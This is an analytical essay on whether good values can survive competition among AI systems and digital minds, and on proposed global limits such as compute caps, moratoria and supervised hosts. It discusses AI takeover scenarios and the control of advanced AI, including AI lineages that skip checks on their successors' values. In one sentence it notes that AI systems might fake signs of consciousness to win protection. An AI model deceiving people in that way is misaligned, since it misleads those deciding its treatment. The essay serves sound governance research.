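An agent with good values could copy its most ruthless competitor until the competition ends, then use the resources it has won for good purposes. For example, two neighbouring civilisations might start to settle an empty universe at the same time, one wanting to fill it with happy people and the other wanting only to expand. The first could send out the same probes as the second, with added instructions to start making happy lives once there is nothing left to claim.

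These instructions would be a very small burden. A probe that can rebuild itself at each star already has to carry vast amounts of technical and astronomical data, so the instructions might add a billionth to its storage and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. After the expansionists had travelled 10 billion light-years, the probes carrying the instructions would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a far smaller gap than random differences in the distances between stars would create.

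The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. On this view, the race ends before a handicap of a trillionth has time to matter. If there were unclaimed stars in every direction forever, even that handicap would be too much, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. The civilisation that wants happy people would burn some stars for speed early on, as Hanson's colonists do, but it would have no reason to burn the last ones it reached.

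Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, makes a more general version of the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that natural selection favours patience, not selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they ultimately plan to do with the resources. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One spends 1% of her wealth each year and the other 3%, so their fortunes grow by about 4% and 2% a year. After 200 years, the patient investor has 98% of their combined wealth.

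History doesn't seem to have favoured patient altruists in this way, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals and human organisations rarely work backwards from distant goals, so an organisation that values expansion for its own sake grows more easily than one that must keep reminding itself why it wants to expand. Second, people cannot copy their values reliably. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation slowly drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. Digital minds might have neither problem, since they could plan far ahead and use error-correcting codes to preserve their goals.

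Christiano expects a bargain among humanity's long-term values to produce a future perhaps ten times worse than his own values would, by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. One reader of the post objected that he was assuming people would build such stable agents in time and give them altruistic values, and that these agents could survive among less stable competitors. The reader suspected that such agents might be too inefficient to survive except as a singleton. Christiano replied that he thought the probability of people managing the transition was above 50% but below 90%.

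Selection for patience might also favour fanatics as much as altruists, because fanatics can care intensely about the far future. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

Christiano later named the idea of copying competitors in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move is never a disadvantage, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use that strategy. The long-run version is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy a competitor uses.

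Christiano imagines that an AI system with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

The symmetry argument works best when agents compete for a fixed total of resources. If an agent can threaten to destroy resources, the total is no longer fixed, and an agent that cares less about the damage has an advantage. Symmetry also fails if some goals are easier to pursue than others. For instance, it may be easier to build an AI system or an institution that pursues a measurable goal, such as profit, than one that pursues something like wisdom.

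The plan also requires the competition to end. If an agent must devote all its resources to competing forever, its good values will make no difference to the world. Agents can spend later only if the unclaimed resources run out and their holdings are then reasonably safe from attack.

### When copying a competitor fails

How much a disadvantage matters depends a lot on whether it happens once or compounds. An agent that gives up 1% of its holdings once, to avoid some wrongful act, still has 99%. If it gave up 1% every year for a thousand years, it would have 0.99^1000 of what it could have had, or about one part in 23,000. The instructions on a probe are a small disadvantage because they barely affect its growth, but other values could be a larger one.

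Moral constraints put good agents at a disadvantage, but its size varies from rival to rival. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an agent with a pointless goal, would lie, steal or break a treaty whenever that served its goal. An agent that refuses to do these things has fewer strategies available. Constraints can also bring benefits, because agents that keep their word can make deals that known liars cannot. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but that short period is weak evidence about which arrangements win among minds that can copy themselves. Bad agents may have constraints too, such as a conqueror whose religion forbids certain weapons.

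Some effective strategies might cause suffering. Suppose two equal powers each have a 50% chance of controlling the future, and one could raise its chance to 60% by running painful experiments on digital minds. If it values controlling the future at 100 units, it would accept up to 10 units of suffering for this advantage. If both powers run the experiments, their chances return to 50% each and the suffering doubles. Two powers that both dislike suffering could agree not to run them. A power that hates suffering has less to offer an indifferent rival. It might give the rival resources in exchange for stopping, but it would then have fewer for the contest. Otherwise, it must either add to the suffering or accept worse odds. A rule that bound both powers would remove this dilemma.

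Good values can also make an agent more vulnerable. An agent committed to protecting biological humans has to defend air, water and crops as well as computers. Some values may be harder to argue for than others, which matters as long as people can be persuaded to change sides. An agent that wants to avoid terrible mistakes may stop to think while a less cautious one goes ahead.

These examples don't show that goodness always loses. Almost any set of values has a disadvantage against some imaginable rival, so the assumption is certain to fail if the critic can pick any possible mind as the rival. The prospects for good values depend on which rivals are likely to exist.

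### Agents that want power for its own sake

Power-maximising agents, which some writers call "locusts", are the most worrying rivals. A paperclip maximiser would save a galaxy for paperclips if it could, but a power-maximising agent might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants galaxies for anything other than power can't copy this strategy everywhere, because it would have nothing left at the end.

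Arms races have the same problem. An ordinary power builds weapons but would rather spend the money on something else. A power-maximising agent may be glad to build them, and its rivals must then match it or risk losing what they have.

The earlier contest model helps explain why a bargain may be impossible. Suppose two rivals would each spend *x* on a fight and could instead settle for the shares they expect to win. An ordinary rival gains *x* by settling. If the other values a unit spent fighting at *b* times a unit kept, it gains *x* − *bx*, which is a loss when *b* is greater than 1. The ordinary rival could offer it up to *x* as compensation, so a deal is possible as long as *b* is no more than 2. An agent that wants the contest itself has a very high *b*, so it would lose more by settling than the ordinary rival could offer.

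Even if *b* is low enough for a deal, the ordinary rival hands resources to an agent that will use them to grow. It may get a century of peace and then face a stronger opponent, unless the deal also makes their borders secure. Unilateral restraint doesn't help either. Refusing to race can start a pattern of cooperation between ordinary rivals, but a power-maximising agent takes what the restrained party leaves.

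It isn't obvious that complete power-maximising agents will ever exist. Sending the first probes to other stars would take a huge effort, and few people would join a project whose only aim was to expand as fast as possible. A project that promised defence, scientific knowledge or a wonderful civilisation would find supporters more easily. But competition could produce such an agent gradually, without anyone intending it, by favouring agents that care slightly more about growth than their neighbours do. Christiano's point about organisations that value expansion for its own sake suggests that this process can start with quite ordinary institutions.

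A world full of these agents might still have some value. They would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and defeat rivals, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings. They might also cooperate with equals when it benefited them. Pleasure, leisure and concern for the weak seem less likely to survive. Christiano sees no law of nature that makes productive people happy, so the result could resemble Bostrom's scenarios of mindless or joyless workers.

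The direct remedy is to forbid anyone from creating power-maximising agents, or at least to stop such agents from becoming strong. This limit would have to be global, because even one agent that escaped it could affect everyone. Whether it would be worth the risk of giving someone the power to enforce it depends on premise 4.

### Values that are costly to pass on

The plan to compete now and spend later works only if agents can keep their values through every change they make to themselves. An AI system might design a better successor, which then designs another. If the system's goals require successors that care about human happiness, it must check each new design for that. A system whose goals require only that its successors have power, whatever their values, can skip much of this work.

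Suppose two lineages of AI systems start at the same size and double their resources with each generation. The careful one takes 10% longer per generation because it checks its successors' values. When the reckless lineage has had 22 generations, the careful one has had 20 and is a quarter of its size. The ratio between their sizes doubles with every further 11 generations of the reckless lineage.

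The reckless lineage may lose its original goals. A reckless paperclip maximiser would soon have descendants that care about something else, so this kind of competition works against it too. It favours tolerant values, such as wanting one's descendants to flourish whatever they become. Human history offers some support for this. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some colonies became very powerful and spread the parent country's language and laws.

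However, an agent whose successors are nothing like it has hardly passed anything on, so selection should favour some stability, though not necessarily the maximum. The best degree probably depends on circumstances. Acting quickly is an advantage, and checking is difficult, when there is unclaimed territory or an untested design that promises large gains. Once technology stops improving, an agent can verify one design thoroughly and then copy it exactly, so almost all the checking is done only once. How much ground a careful lineage loses before then depends on how long rapid change lasts, which nobody knows.

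An advocate of this argument made two rough personal guesses: that it had at least a 30% chance of being right, and that a future run by such evolving successors would be, on average, about 10% as good as one that humans controlled. By the second guess, such a future would lose most of its value but still be much better than one full of paperclips.

### Defence dominance in space

If holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a condition called defence dominance, an agent with uncompetitive values can keep what it has. Assadi cites the people of the Andaman Islands, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Some still live that way. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect for some states. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence.

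Space may favour defenders because an attacker has to send its forces across light-years and slow them down on arrival, while a defender can build weapons from material it already has. Distance may eventually make attacks between groups of galaxies impossible, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will carry them too far apart for anything to travel between them.

Suppose that seizing a star system takes 100 times the resources its owner uses to defend it. If the owner uses 1% of the system's resources on defence, an attacker must use as much as the whole system is worth, so no attacker seeking a profit would try. But a power-maximising agent that enjoys using resources might attack at a loss. If it held half of all resources, it could overwhelm an owner who held 1% and used a tenth of that on defence, because the attack would take only 10% of the total (0.01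 × 0.1 × 100). To be safe from such an agent, small owners need a much larger defensive advantage than they need against attackers seeking a profit.

Defence may also be physically difficult. The most efficient structures for collecting energy and running computations may be huge, fragile and too slow to dodge incoming fire, so their owners might have to sacrifice some productivity for safety. Attackers might be able to set off destructive chain reactions, for instance by making stars explode or collapsing matter into black holes. A defence that can stop an invasion may not work against an enemy willing to destroy everything.

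One commenter in an online discussion put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and estimated that letting power-maximising agents loose would therefore lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This assumes that such agents take everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if defence is easier. But defence protects only what someone already holds. If power-maximising agents were first to claim 30% of the unoccupied galaxies, good agents would keep only 70% of the value even if defence were easier. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, a loss of 44%. The loss is close to 20% only if few power-maximising agents exist during settlement, or if they start with few resources.

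Defence dominance may make that period more dangerous, because whoever reaches a star first can keep it. Suppose two civilisations set out from the same place at the highest physically safe speed, but one first spends a century thinking about what it wants. It will reach every star a century late and find each one defended. If attack were easier, it might be able to take some of them. The civilisations could agree in advance to divide the stars, as in the race for the cosmic commons, but power-maximising agents might not accept or keep such an agreement.

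The same commenter gave a rough 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody would gain territory by it, so it might be possible even where defenders otherwise have the advantage. This would change the argument for a limit, since a single reckless or malicious owner could ruin what everyone else had defended, and the others would have to prevent the attempt wherever it might happen.

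### What secure borders would shelter

Borders that keep out conquerors would also protect an owner who filled a star system with tormented minds, because outsiders who wanted to free those minds would face the same obstacles as any other attacker.

The more an owner holds, the more this protects it. Suppose the ratio is again 100 to 1, and a cruel owner holds a millionth of all resources and spends half of its holdings on defence. Outsiders would need to spend 50 millionths of all resources to break in, which they could easily do if enough of them contributed. If the cruel owner instead held 1% of all resources and spent half of that on defence, outsiders would need to spend 50% of all resources. They might reasonably decide that this was too much, since the same resources could support an enormous number of good lives.

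Even a rescue that takes few resources has difficulties. News of the abuse, if it got out at all, could be thousands of years old by the time it arrived from a distant system. An attack might kill the prisoners or lead the owner to carry out a threat against them. Once the expansion of the universe has cut off a group of galaxies, nobody outside can help the minds inside it.

Defence dominance therefore protects good values from conquest, but it also protects rulers who create suffering or exploit their workers. Someone who fears only value erosion may decide that secure borders make a global limit unnecessary, but those who fear suffering have reason to want a rule in place before borders become secure, and to make settlers accept it before they leave.

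A coalition that breaks into every cruel owner's territory is also not much of an alternative to a global limit. If it acts consistently and everyone knows what will provoke it, it is already enforcing a rule on all owners within its reach.

### Converging moral views

These defences would be unnecessary if everyone came to want roughly the same things, and those things were good. Assadi considers three ways moral views might converge. People who disagree about politics may really disagree about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and better social science could settle those disputes. There may be objective moral truths that people would discover through careful inquiry, as they discover truths of physics. If there are none, people might still reach similar values by reflecting on the ones they already have.

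All three are possible, but none is close to certain. Social scientists already agree on some facts that voters and governments ignore. If values depend on reflection, people may reflect in different ways, or start from such different views that they never agree. Discovering a moral truth also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, just as a sadist could know exactly how much his victims suffer and still hurt them.

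Greater wealth might reduce conflict even without agreement about morals. Most people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose two equally rich powers can fight over their combined wealth, and the loser keeps only one unit, just enough to survive. If the value of wealth to each power rises with its logarithm, and each starts with 2 units, a power will fight only if its chance of winning is above 63%. If each starts with 100 units, the chance must be above 87%. But for a power that values every unit equally, any chance above 50% is enough, however rich it is. Assadi warns that diminishing returns are a feature of present human psychology and might not last.

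*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) treats morality as an adaptation to problems of cooperation, and argues that evolving AI systems would face the same pressure to cooperate. It also suggests that material resources bring diminishing benefits, so advanced AI may have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies.

The claim about cooperation is plausible among agents that can help or harm one another. It is less plausible for a digital mind whose owner can delete it at will, because the owner doesn't need its cooperation in the same way. The claim about diminishing returns would have to hold for nearly everyone. If 99 civilisations stay at home because they have enough, and one wants as many galaxies as possible, that one will end up with most of the galaxies.

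*Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, offers a more hopeful view, even if only a narrow range of futures would be very good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Natural selection also produced wings more than once without anyone aiming at them. People in the future might likewise reach a very good outcome.

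Engineers succeeded at flight because they could choose what to build, but in an evolutionary future people have lost much of that choice. Selection produced wings because flying helped animals survive, and it would produce a good future only to the extent that good values also helped those who held them to compete.

### Trade between different values

Agents that never agree about values can still trade. Suppose there are 10 nearby galaxies and 90 distant ones, and two powers each own half of each group. The first cares only about the nearby galaxies. The second wants as many galaxies as possible for happy people, wherever those galaxies are. If the second swaps its 5 nearby galaxies for the first power's 45 distant ones, the first gets everything it wanted and the second gets 90% of what it wanted. Without the trade, each would have had half of what it wanted.

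Trade of this kind could make a multipolar world almost as good, by each side's standards, as a world that side ruled alone. It could also help a small group of altruists, who could trade away things they don't need, such as prestige or a historic location, for more resources. Christiano suspects that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because others have little reason to create large numbers of happy people.

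The benefits of trade depend on how the parties' values differ. If both want as many galaxies as possible, a swap cannot make both better off, although they can still agree not to fight. Trade also requires secure ownership and a way for the parties to hold each other to a deal. Holding each other to a deal is difficult across light-years and may require the common enforcement that trade was supposed to replace.

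Markets respond to what buyers want, weighted by what they can pay. A paperclip maker and a staple maker, both unconscious, could trade profitably and keep building new factories with nobody there to enjoy any of it. A digital prisoner in the same economy would have no property to trade for its release. Only someone who knew about the prisoner, cared about it and had the resources could buy its freedom, and its owner could refuse to sell.

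## What a global limit could restrict

The truth of Premise 3, that a limited global rule could prevent the three harms, depends on what the rule restricts. A rule against torment would free the digital prisoner whose owner refuses to sell, but a rule that only rationed hardware might not, and a rule against grabbing stars would not help the prisoner at all. Some proposals restrict how much computing anyone may do or what they may compute. Others restrict the creation of digital minds, expansion into space, the places where computing happens, or the right to build advanced AI.

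### Caps on the amount of computing

The most detailed proposals come from people who worry about today's AI companies. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, or "train", until the system performs well. Developers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two caps. No AI system's output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The total includes every computation that could have changed the output, even the training of a larger system that helped to teach this one. Developers would have to report any system above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. (About a thousand H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI, can run at the second of these rates.)

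Aguirre chose computing because it is much easier to count and control than software. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing, but only one firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another makes most of the chips. He accepts that total computation is a very imperfect guide to what a system can do. The cap on total computation would keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the cap on speed would keep them from operating too quickly. He expects the two caps to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They probably would not stop less capable AI that could still disrupt society, so he adds licences and strict legal liability.

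Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that restricts AI training worldwide.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
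|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Lower threshold | Report from 10^25 FLOP | Seek approval from 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of existing systems | Counts towards the total | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
| Hardware that needs supervision | Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second | Clusters larger than 16 H100s |

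The lower limits would cover systems that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 systems had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these systems, since many are freely available, but would ban large modifications to them. They prefer low thresholds because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, and they think a threshold set too high could be disastrous.

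Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An owner with too little hardware to need supervision would therefore find it impractical to break the training ban.

Better methods would make any fixed cap less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in just over six years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^27 FLOP today. Both proposals let the authorities lower the caps in response.

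All these caps are meant to prevent dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, calls itself a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says MIRI's main concern is catastrophe and human extinction. The caps were not designed to protect digital minds, save distant stars or keep up the wages of copied workers. A cap could still reduce waste if it stopped rivals from racing to train ever larger systems.

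A cap on computing power would not prevent cruelty to digital minds that run below the cap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain's abilities. If a digital mind needs that much, sixteen H100s at half speed could run sixteen victims in a private basement exempt from inspection. Aguirre's speed cap would let a single system run 100,000 of them, and an owner could have several systems. A training cap might not apply to a brain emulation, because the emulation is made from a scan. To prevent even one victim, a cap would have to ban private ownership of even a single H100, and as hardware improved it would have to cover ordinary computers too.

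A global limit could instead restrict the world's total hardware. The draft treaty allows its governing council to limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no state can build up a stockpile, leave the treaty and quickly train a superintelligence. In a future economy of digital minds, such a limit would hold down the number of minds, including those with good lives. If one owner in a million is cruel, halving the hardware would halve the torment but leave the fraction of computing power used for it unchanged. Scarce hardware could also make exploitation more profitable for its owners, as in the example of the 64,000 digital lawyers.

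Quantity limits are attractive because an enforcer only has to find the chips and count the operations, not understand them. Aguirre thinks overseers could rely on usage reports from the chips, without seeing anyone's data or models. Scher and colleagues ask for more, including access to the code and data for larger training runs, because their treaty also restricts which methods developers may use.

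### Bans on particular computations

Roko's rule against unwanted torture restricts the purpose of a computation, regardless of its size. A broader rule, almost as short, could forbid torturing, killing or controlling a sentient being against its will and allow everything else.

That sentence could prohibit a great deal. If ending a temporary copy counts as killing, the rule could outlaw the short-lived workers who do most of the jobs in Hanson's scenario, unless each copy consents to its end. If owning a mind counts as controlling it, the rule abolishes digital slavery, and if paying a worker just enough to keep running also counts as control, it regulates wages too. A ban on purposes can therefore be as narrow as a law against torture or as broad as a labour code, depending on how an enforcer interprets a few words.

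Drafters must also decide whether a ban should depend on intent or effect. A ban on computations intended to cause suffering would cover sadists and extortionists, but not a biologist who simulates predators or a firm that tests a thousand versions of a mind under stress, because neither wants anyone to suffer. A ban on computations that cause suffering, whatever the intent, would cover all four. Since indifference may cause more suffering than cruelty, a ban based on effect would probably prevent much more suffering, but it would also expose many well-meaning people to prosecution.

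To apply the rule, an enforcer would have to inspect the programs a computer runs, because its electricity use doesn't show whether it is running chess games or torturing a simulated mind. The enforcer would need to find out whether a program contains a mind, how that mind feels, and perhaps whether it agreed to its treatment. Cederborg's example of OldSteve, who consents to a life of misery, suggests that even full access to the program would not settle every case.

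The rule could instead list the purposes it allows. Scher and colleagues take this approach to AI methods. Under their proposal, training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, with exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. With a list of approved computations, the enforcer would not have to prove that an unfamiliar program contains a victim, because anything unfamiliar would be illegal until someone approved it. But the list would forbid most new ideas by default. It would leave far fewer choices open than a ban on torture, so its scope would be far wider by the earlier test.

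The draft treaty also contains a ban based on purpose, which prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence, however little computing it needs. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a cap would fail without such a ban, because steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A quite different approach to AI might need little specialised hardware.

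Waste is harder to prevent by banning computing for certain purposes. A rule could forbid creating power-maximising agents, but it could hardly forbid ordinary owners from running computations that help them compete, since most useful work does that.

### Limits on creating and copying minds

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium on what he calls synthetic phenomenology, or conscious experience in artificial systems. Until 2050, it would ban all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears an explosion of suffering, in which people unknowingly create minds that suffer and multiply the suffering by copying them before anyone understands what has happened.

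By the median estimate in Caviola and Saad's survey, a moratorium that held until 2050 would have about an even chance of preventing digital minds that developers would otherwise create by then. But unless states renewed it, developers could start building them as soon as it expired, with much better hardware.

*Three kinds of digital minds governance*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, places a moratorium of this kind among three approaches. Preventive governance tries to stop people from creating digital minds, or at least to reduce how many they create. Protective governance accepts that digital minds will exist and forbids mistreating them. It defines mistreatment narrowly, as actively damaging their basic interests, which might include avoiding pointless suffering and arbitrary destruction. Integrative governance gives digital minds a place in society, for instance through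 rights to own property, make contracts or vote.

A digital lawyer might have an owner who copies her, keeps everything she earns and plans to delete her when a better version comes out. She would never exist under prevention. Protection might stop her owner from tormenting or deleting her, but he could still own her and take her earnings. Integration could let her resign and keep what she earns, but competition from free copies would still push her wage down to the cost of her upkeep unless the law also limited copying.

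The post gives several reasons to prevent the creation of digital minds. If people create them soon, they seem likely to mistreat them. If the minds are highly capable, people might also have to choose between respecting the minds' interests and keeping humans safe. And a ban could be an acceptable compromise between people who care about digital minds and people who don't, since neither group would have to provide for the minds' welfare.

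One reader objected that if good and bad experiences are equally likely, there is no more reason to fear creating digital minds than to welcome it, and that if good experiences are more likely, waiting means missing out on good lives. This objection is fair against a permanent ban but weaker against a temporary one, because people can still create happy minds later, with better knowledge, but cannot undo suffering that has already happened. It also assumes that equally intense suffering and happiness matter equally.

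Protection might be hard to separate from integration. According to the post, leading AI systems already have abilities that would give them a wide range of interests if they mattered morally. The first digital minds might therefore deserve much more than freedom from mistreatment. Integration could also attract allies who have no moral concern for digital minds, since some people may support AI rights for economic or safety reasons.

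All three approaches create bad incentives. If the law penalises signs of consciousness, developers have a reason to hide or remove those signs while leaving the consciousness in place. If signs of consciousness bring protection, AI systems have a reason to fake them. A system that cannot fake them might try to become conscious, and the number of protected minds could grow until there were too many to protect. Developers could also respond to a strict local law by moving, so a rule to prevent the creation of digital minds everywhere would have to be global.

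Each approach requires an enforcer to observe more than the one before. Prevention requires a test for whether a system is a digital mind and a way to find the systems that pass it. Protection requires the same test, an account of what is good or bad for each kind of mind, and monitoring for as long as the mind runs. Integration also requires a way to establish identity, because a state that pays benefits or counts votes must know whether it is dealing with one person or forty copies. A limit on copying requires a register of who made each copy, though an official could keep it without knowing how any of the copies feels.

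### Limits on expansion

Restricting the settlement of space would deal with waste most directly. The parties could ban launches until they agree on who gets which stars. They could also cap the speed of probes, or the share of a star's energy that any owner may collect.

By Sandberg's formulas, about 50 of every 100 tonnes would arrive as payload if probes were limited to half the speed of light, compared with 13 at 87% of light speed. If everyone obeyed the limit, nobody would fall behind, but the slower probes could never reach the most distant galaxies.

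An energy quota could stop owners from fighting over a star but still leave each of them able to do enormous harm. If ten billion people shared the Sun's whole output equally, each would receive about 4 × 10^16 watts, enough to run nearly two quadrillion digital minds at 20 watts each. If they had to stay on Earth and share only the sunlight that falls on it, each would have about 17 megawatts, enough for 870,000 minds. Keeping civilisation on one planet would cut the number of minds any one owner could torment by a factor of about two billion. It would cut the number of good lives by the same factor, so only someone who expects the future to be bad on balance would want this limit for this reason.

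An enforcer could leave private computers alone and monitor launches, occupied territory and energy use. Large projects would be easy to notice because the energy a computer uses becomes heat that it has to release. Machinery that captured most of a star's light would therefore glow in the infrared.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is already a binding rule of this general kind. It forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon, planets or any other part of space. But it doesn't cap how much energy or material anyone may use there, so it would not clearly stop a company from turning an asteroid into computers. Since 2015, American law has let companies own the resources they extract in space.

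### Computing only on supervised hosts

A global limit could restrict where people compute, requiring everyone to do it where someone can supervise them. The fullest version is the arrangement of superintelligent hosts and tenants described earlier, which came out of an online discussion about torture on private computers. The tenants can live as they like, and even create new AI systems, as long as they don't endanger security or take resources that belong to others. Because no unsupervised hardware remains, nobody can secretly improve an AI system to the point where it could seize power.

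The arrangement's proposer also suggested that hosts could influence tenants without giving them orders, by charging for computing power according to what each tenant computes. A tenant facing a high price could pay it, switch to computations the host values more, or move to another host.

Suppose ten hosts charge $1 an hour for ordinary computations, but nine of them charge $1,000 an hour for computations that involve torment because they dislike it. If the tenth charges $1.10, every sadist will go there and pay ten cents extra, however much the other nine charge. Pricing therefore reduces suffering only if all the hosts charge a high price for torment, and an agreement among them to do so would be a global limit. Unlike a ban, such an agreement would still allow torment by a sadist rich enough to pay.

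Competition among hosts protects tenants better than it protects anyone the tenants mistreat. A host that overcharges its tenants or spies on them needlessly may lose them to other hosts. But a mind that a tenant has created inside its own computation cannot switch hosts, because it is not itself a tenant. To protect such minds, the hosts would have to give every mind on their hardware the right to leave, and someone would have to pay to run any that left.

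The proponent expects hosts to treat their tenants well because hosts don't need their tenants' work. Farmers keep chickens in poor conditions because that makes meat and eggs cheaper, but a superintelligence would lack this motive for abuse, since it could do its tenants' work better itself. This also makes the pricing harder to understand, because tenants who can do nothing useful for a host have no obvious way to pay it. They would need their own resources, perhaps a guaranteed share of the hardware, and the host would have to respect their claim even though it could take those resources back.

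Another participant doubted that several superintelligences would keep such an agreement. People cooperate partly because they need one another's help and partly because they want to be liked. An AI system could copy itself when it needed help, and it might not care about being liked, so each host would have to worry that the others would betray it as soon as they could. The proponent answered that hosts could learn to predict one another as they learn about the rest of the world, and could talk and set up incentives as nations do. This is a reason to think cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. The proponent also thought that AI systems well below superintelligence might be able to serve as hosts, which would let the arrangement start sooner.

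Current proposals include modest versions of the idea. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Aguirre describes chips that stop working unless a remote "governor" regularly renews their permission, so a chip could stay in its owner's building under supervision. The permission could require signatures from several governors, so that no single governor controlled the chip.

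Moving computers to supervised hosts lets the hosts enforce other rules, which could cover torment, copying, working conditions or energy use, but the move prevents no harm by itself. To enforce rules on torment, the hosts would have to be able to see almost everything their tenants do.

### A single developer of advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes restricting *who* may build advanced AI. Under an international treaty, MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop AI beyond a certain level. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above a threshold. The proposal suggests 10^24 FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues later chose for their ban. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, member states would check one another's enforcement, and the threshold would fall as methods improved.

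The consortium would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth. It would start by rebuilding existing abilities in forms it could prove safe. If that succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems, stopping whenever it could not prove safety. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. Development of narrower AI could continue elsewhere.

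Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that gathering research in one place could slow it. As an alternative, they mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. Aguirre would endorse a similar plan, *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own caps.

At first, MAGIC would fall short of a singleton, because it would depend on its members for money and enforcement, and they would keep their armies. That could change if it succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe general AI to automate a large fraction of the economic tasks that people now do. If the consortium controlled such systems and had kept its members from building their own, it might become stronger than all of them combined. It could also use its position to decide matters far outside AI research, so it would fail both conditions for a limit that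 falls short of a singleton. Handing the systems over to member states might prevent this, but it would end the monopoly that was supposed to keep everyone safe.

Exclusive development would end the race among developers and so reduce one kind of waste. Its effects on digital minds would depend almost entirely on the consortium. If the most advanced AI systems can suffer, the consortium alone would at first decide how to treat them, so a mistake would affect them all.

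### The forms compared

| What the limit restricts | Suffering | Waste | Exploitation | What an enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing by each AI system | Little effect below the cap | Slows races to train larger systems | Little effect | Chips and the number of operations |
| Total hardware | Falls along with good lives | Slows races to build hardware | May enrich hardware owners | Chip factories and sales |
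| Purpose | Large reduction if the ban covers effects | Little effect | Falls if the ban covers ownership and exit | What programs do and how minds feel |
| Creation of digital minds | Prevents it in digital minds | Little effect, and loses good lives | Prevents it in digital minds | Which systems are minds |
| Copying | Limits the number of victims | Little effect | Can keep wages above upkeep | Who makes each copy |
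| Expansion | Limits its scale | Large reduction | Little effect | Launches, territory and energy use |
| Place of computing | Depends on the hosts' rules | Depends on the hosts' rules | Depends on the hosts' rules | Nearly everything tenants run |
| Right to develop advanced AI | Depends on the developer | Ends the race among developers | Depends on the developer | Large training runs everywhere |

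How intrusive a limit has to be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A limit meant only to prevent waste could rely on rules about stars and energy, without inspection of private computers. One meant to prevent low wages would need a reliable count of copies of digital minds. A limit meant to prevent suffering would be the hardest to enforce, because inspectors could detect violations only by examining the content of the computation. Even a complete ban on digital minds would require inspectors to tell a mind from an ordinary program.

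### The legal position in November 2026

As of late November 2026, no publicly known treaty sets a binding limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues wrote a year earlier that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. Proposals continue to appear. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on advanced AI development.

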